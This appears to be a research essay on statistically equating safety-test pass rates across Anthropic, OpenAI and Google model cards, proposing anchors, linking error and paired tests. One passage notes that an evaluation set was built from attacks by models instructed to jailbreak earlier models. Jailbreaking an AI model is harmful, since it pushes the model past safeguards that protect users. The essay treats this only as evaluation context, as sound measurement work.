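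In May 2025, Anthropic reported a harmless response rate of 98.43% for Claude Opus 4 on clear violations of its Usage Policy, using tens of thousands of prompts in several languages. For the *System Card Addendum* (2025), which introduced Opus 4.1 that August, Anthropic added policy areas, refreshed a small subset of the prompts, limited the test to English, and ran Opus 4 again.

| Model and test | Harmless response rate | Failure rate | Logits |
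|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4, May test | 98.43% (± 0.30) | 1.57% | 4.14 |
| Opus 4, August test | 97.27% (± 0.43) | 2.73% | 3.57 |
| Opus 4.1, August test | 98.76% (± 0.29) | 1.24% | 4.38 |

Comparing the scores in each model's own card gives a 21% drop in failures, but comparing both models on the August test gives a 55% drop. Anthropic made the second comparison, though it called the improvement slight.

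Anthropic doesn't give a confidence level for these margins. If they are 95% margins, dividing each by p(1 − p) converts it to logits, and the margin of a difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins.

| Comparison | Difference in logits | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 in May to Opus 4.1 in August | 0.24 | −0.07 to 0.55 |
| Opus 4 to Opus 4.1, both in August | 0.80 | 0.52 to 1.09 |
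| Apparent increase in the test's difficulty | 0.57 | 0.31 to 0.82 |

(The first and third estimates don't add up exactly to the second because of rounding.) The comparison across cards is consistent with no change, while the comparison on the August test shows a clear gain.

The August margins of error are about what 5,500 independent responses per model would give. At that sample size, Opus 4 would have failed about 150 times and Opus 4.1 about 69 times. The May margins are wider than tens of thousands of independent responses would give, possibly because translations of the same prompt tend to pass or fail together and Anthropic allowed for this.

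With only one anchor model, the 0.57 logits can't be traced to a cause. The new prompts, the switch to English, a different grader or a change in how Anthropic ran Opus 4 could each account for some of it. In May, Anthropic also reported a score of 98.76% for Opus 4 with extra safeguards for biology prompts, but it doesn't say whether those safeguards were on in August. If they were, 98.76% is the right May score to use. Opus 4.1 had the same score in August, so the gain across cards disappears and the apparent change in the test rises to 0.80 logits.

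One anchor is also not enough to estimate linking error, but Opus 4's two modes give some indication of it. The test appears 0.42 logits harder based on standard mode and 0.80 harder based on extended thinking. This difference could be due to chance, but the two modes would lead to considerably different corrections.

Equating is most useful here for comparing Claude Opus 4.1 with Claude Sonnet 3.7, which neither card does. Sonnet 3.7 scored 98.96% on the May test, and Opus 4.1 scored slightly lower, 98.76%, on a different test. Adding 0.57 logits to Opus 4.1's result gives it an estimated 99.3% on the May test, 0.39 logits above Sonnet 3.7. The interval for that difference is −0.02 to 0.79 before any linking error, so the apparent decline probably isn't real, but the evidence for an improvement is weak.

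Anthropic could link the two tests better using its own records. Since it refreshed only a small subset of the prompts, many English prompts must appear in both. Comparing Opus 4's May and August results on those prompts would separate the effect of new prompts and languages from everything else.

### Apparent regressions at OpenAI

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that the new flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, responded safely in 94.5% of its self-harm conversations. The same table gives GPT-5.5 a new score of 91.7%, and compared with that, failures fell by a third, from 8.3% to 5.5%. But OpenAI had reported a score of 95.9% for GPT-5.5 in April, and compared with that earlier score, failures seem to have risen by a third, from 4.1% to 5.5%.

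Other OpenAI cards give similar results. The *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has a new self-harm score for GPT-5.2 Instant, which first appeared in the *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI also introduced a test for emotional reliance, or unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, in the *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) and used it again two weeks later in the *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025).

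| Test and models | Older model, earlier card | Older model, newer card | Newer model | Change across cards, logits | Change within newer card, logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm, GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 95.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | −0.31 | +0.44 |
| Self-harm, GPT-5.2 Instant to GPT-5.3 Instant | 93.8% | 92.3% | 89.5% | −0.57 | −0.34 |
| Emotional reliance, GPT-5 Instant (October) to GPT-5.1 Instant | 97.6% | 98.6% | 94.5% | −0.86 | −1.41 |

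Comparing across cards reverses the direction of the first change, exaggerates the second and understates the third.

The gain in self-harm scores from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol is uncertain. OpenAI doesn't publish the number of conversations, and a difference of 2.8 percentage points would need about 630 per model to be significant in an ordinary test. OpenAI concluded that the GPT-5.6 models perform similarly to their predecessors on everything except gore. A careful report would therefore say that self-harm responses showed no clear change.

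It is also unclear why GPT-5.5's score fell by 0.75 logits between April and July. OpenAI tests the latest version of each older model, so either the model or the test may have changed. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Thinking are also in both the April and July tables, but they don't help show which changed, because their July scores appear to be copied from April. All 24 of their scores are identical in both tables, while seven of GPT-5.5's eight scores changed. OpenAI also merged its hate and harassment tests in July, yet the three older models' scores for the merged test are the same as their April scores for hate alone.

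OpenAI notes that its results vary somewhat between runs, so 24 exact matches suggest that it copied the older scores instead of rerunning the models. If so, some rows of the July table mix results from different tests. An analyst who used all four models as anchors would then estimate that the self-harm test had become about 0.19 logits harder, by averaging one real shift with three zeros that came from copied scores. Printing the date of each run beside the score would prevent this mistake.

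A similar problem seems to have affected a published claim of improvement. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.4 Thinking had improved significantly on non-violent illicit requests, scoring 100% against GPT-5.2's 92.3%. The April table gives GPT-5.2 a score of 99.3%, which reduces the gain to 0.7 percentage points. On sexual content involving minors, the score fell from 99.1% to 96.6% between the two models in the March table but rose from 94.8% to 96.6% in the April table. GPT-5.4's scores are the same in both tables, so the reversal comes from GPT-5.2's new score.

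The emotional reliance test has better anchors, because OpenAI identified two versions of GPT-5 Instant by date and included both in both cards. The August version's score rose from 50.7% to 68.8%, and the October version's rose from 97.6% to 98.6%. These are increases of 0.76 and 0.55 logits, so the test appears to have become easier for both a weak model and a strong one. A line through the two points has a slope of 1.06, close to the slope of 1 that a constant shift would give. It puts GPT-5.1 Instant at about 90% on the October test, well below the October version's 97.6%. Two anchors aren't enough to check whether the relationship is linear, but GPT-5.1 Instant also scores clearly below the October version within the newer table.

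Estimates from ordinary traffic can show false improvements when the estimation method changes. OpenAI estimated in April that 0.056% of GPT-5.5's turns might break its harassment policy, and in July that 0.0086% of GPT-5.6 Sol's might. That is an apparent 85% reduction, but OpenAI had substantially changed its simulation method and warned against comparing the two estimates. When it ran both models through the new method, it found no significant change in harassment.

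### When a paired comparison is enough

If a developer runs both models on the same prompts with the same settings and grader, it doesn't need to equate their scores. It can compare the models with McNemar's test, which uses only the prompts that one model passed and the other failed. If the models are equally likely to fail, each of these prompts is as likely to be a failure for one model as for the other.

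Suppose an old model fails 20 of 1,000 prompts and a new one fails 10. An ordinary test that ignores the pairing gives a p-value of about 0.07. McNemar's result depends on how many failures the models share:

| Both models failed | Only the old model failed | Only the new model failed | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 20 | 10 | 0.10 |

The published pass rates are 98% and 99% in every row. A reader needs the counts in the middle columns to know which row applies, and a developer can publish those counts without revealing any prompts.

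OpenAI's extremism scores are an exception, because readers can work out the paired result from the published rates. Every score below 100% in its April, July and August 2026 tables fits a whole number out of 53 conversations. GPT-5.5's 92.5% is 49 out of 53, or four failures, and GPT-5.4 had none. If both models faced the same 53 conversations, they differed on only those four. That gives a p-value of 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 0.125, so the fall from 100% could easily be chance.

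Pairing makes little difference when the models rarely fail on the same prompts. For its traffic simulations, OpenAI uses Fisher's exact test, which ignores pairing, at a 10% significance level and without correcting for testing several categories. It reports a 40% rise in disallowed sexual content and a fall of roughly 40% in disallowed mental health responses. At the 10% level, ten unchanged categories would produce about one false alarm on average, so a single significant category is weak evidence of change.

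Neither a paired test nor equating removes bias in how a developer chose the prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares models on a fixed set of attacks generated by models instructed to jailbreak earlier GPT models, and OpenAI expected those earlier models to do badly. Half the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI hadn't used to create Astra's training data, which tests whether Astra's resistance carries over to unfamiliar attacks. But including them doesn't make the set neutral between Astra and its predecessors, so even a highly significant McNemar result could overstate Astra's lead.

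### What the report would contain

An equated report would keep the pass rates and add the information needed to connect them. Current cards already include some of it.

| Information | What to publish | Current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scales | θ for harmful requests and θ for over-refusal, each with its standard error | Anthropic reports the two rates separately. OpenAI plots them against each other for GPT-6 Astra |
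| Anchors | Which prompts and models appear in both tests, with the shift for each | Developers rerun older models but seldom identify the shared prompts |
| Linking error | Its size, or a statement that too few anchors exist to estimate it | Absent from the cards discussed here |
| Grader | Its version, and a sample of old responses graded by both the old and new graders | OpenAI attributed part of GPT-5.2 Instant's lower jailbreak score to grader errors, but not how much |
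| System | Model version, run date, reasoning setting, system prompt and filters | OpenAI describes some of these |
| Raw results | Failures and total responses for each category | Mostly percentages |

Readers need dates and test settings to compare safety scores, even when the model's name stays the same. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), an August update, distinguishes the July and August versions of GPT-5.6 Sol by month and explains that OpenAI ran the safety tests at the lowest reasoning setting and without system-level safeguards. Sol's score on gore was 70.8% in July and 76.5% in August, but without knowing the July setting, a reader can't tell how much of the gain came from the new version.

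The report should also include the method for calculating error bars. For its capability tests, OpenAI uses a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the model's attempts. OpenAI warns that these intervals can be too narrow when pass rates are near 0% or 100% and there are few attempts. Most refusal scores are near 100%, so their intervals could easily have the same problem.

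For Opus 4.1, the main finding could fit in a short paragraph:

> On the August 2025 English test, Opus 4.1 failed 1.24% of harmful requests and Opus 4 failed 2.73%, an improvement of 0.80 logits (95% interval 0.52 to 1.09). Over-refusal rates were 0.08% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Opus 4, with no detectable difference. Only one model connects this test with the May version, so linking error can't be estimated and this report doesn't give a longer trend.

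This has no θ from a fitted IRT model, because Anthropic hasn't published results for individual prompts.

Researchers have already asked for most of what these reports would include. Bean and colleagues asked for documentation of changes to a test, Chouldechova and colleagues for scoring rules, Fiedler for grader error rates, and Costa for anchors chosen in advance. PISA already reports linking error for school tests.

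Companies have mostly responded with warnings. In its cards up to April 2026, OpenAI cautioned that older models' scores "may vary slightly" from those published at launch, but GPT-5.2's score on non-violent illicit requests changed by seven points between March and April. Since July, OpenAI has warned that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with its latest ones. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* includes a similar warning because the company had updated its evaluations and prompt sets.

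These warnings are correct, but they leave readers unable to follow a trend. Google's cards make this especially difficult. The *Gemini 3.5 Flash Model Card* lists changes from Gemini 3 Flash, such as −3.9% for text safety, instead of a rate for each model. Without the rates, readers can't convert a change to logits or tell whether a test is saturated.

### Objections

Equating requires testing more models than a launch comparison does, and the extra work comes when staff are busiest. The computing costs seem manageable, though. Twenty open-weight models answering 5,500 prompts each would produce 110,000 responses, about a fifth of what four models would produce on the 140,000 harder prompts that Anthropic wrote for Opus 4.6. Human labels for checking the grader would probably cost more than the computing. A developer could do the full equating only when it changes the test, and publish the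 link after the launch.

Developers have good reason to keep prompts private, but they could still publish a table with a random code for each prompt, its broad category, and whether each model passed. Outsiders could use this table to run McNemar's test, estimate difficulties and look for drifting anchors. It wouldn't help them judge whether the prompts are any good, so somebody outside the company would still have to read the prompts. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, complained that OpenAI had given "vanishingly little detail" about what its Production Benchmarks test, and the table wouldn't answer that complaint.

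Few readers know what a gain of 0.80 logits means. Near the ceiling, where a model passes almost every item, it divides the failure rate by about e^0.80, or 2.2. A report can give that ratio beside the failure counts and leave the logits to a technical appendix. Readers have good reason to distrust a change that a developer can't explain without referring to θ. A single official-looking scale may also hide the categories where a model got worse, so a report should keep the harm categories separate unless the data support combining them.

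The most serious objection is that a developer that chooses its own anchors can keep only the prompts on which its new model improved, or train on the anchors until they become easy. Publishing a cryptographic hash of the anchor set before testing would expose later substitutions, but not a biased initial choice or training on the prompts. An outside body could choose the anchors, keep them private and maintain a panel of unchanging open-weight models. The same body would receive the results for every prompt and publish the equating link.

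Testing would still expose the outside body's prompts to the developer, so the body would have to replace them periodically. It would also need some control over the settings, since a developer could otherwise turn on an extra filter for the test. Even so, readers would no longer have to rely on one company for the model, the test and the evidence that the test hasn't changed.
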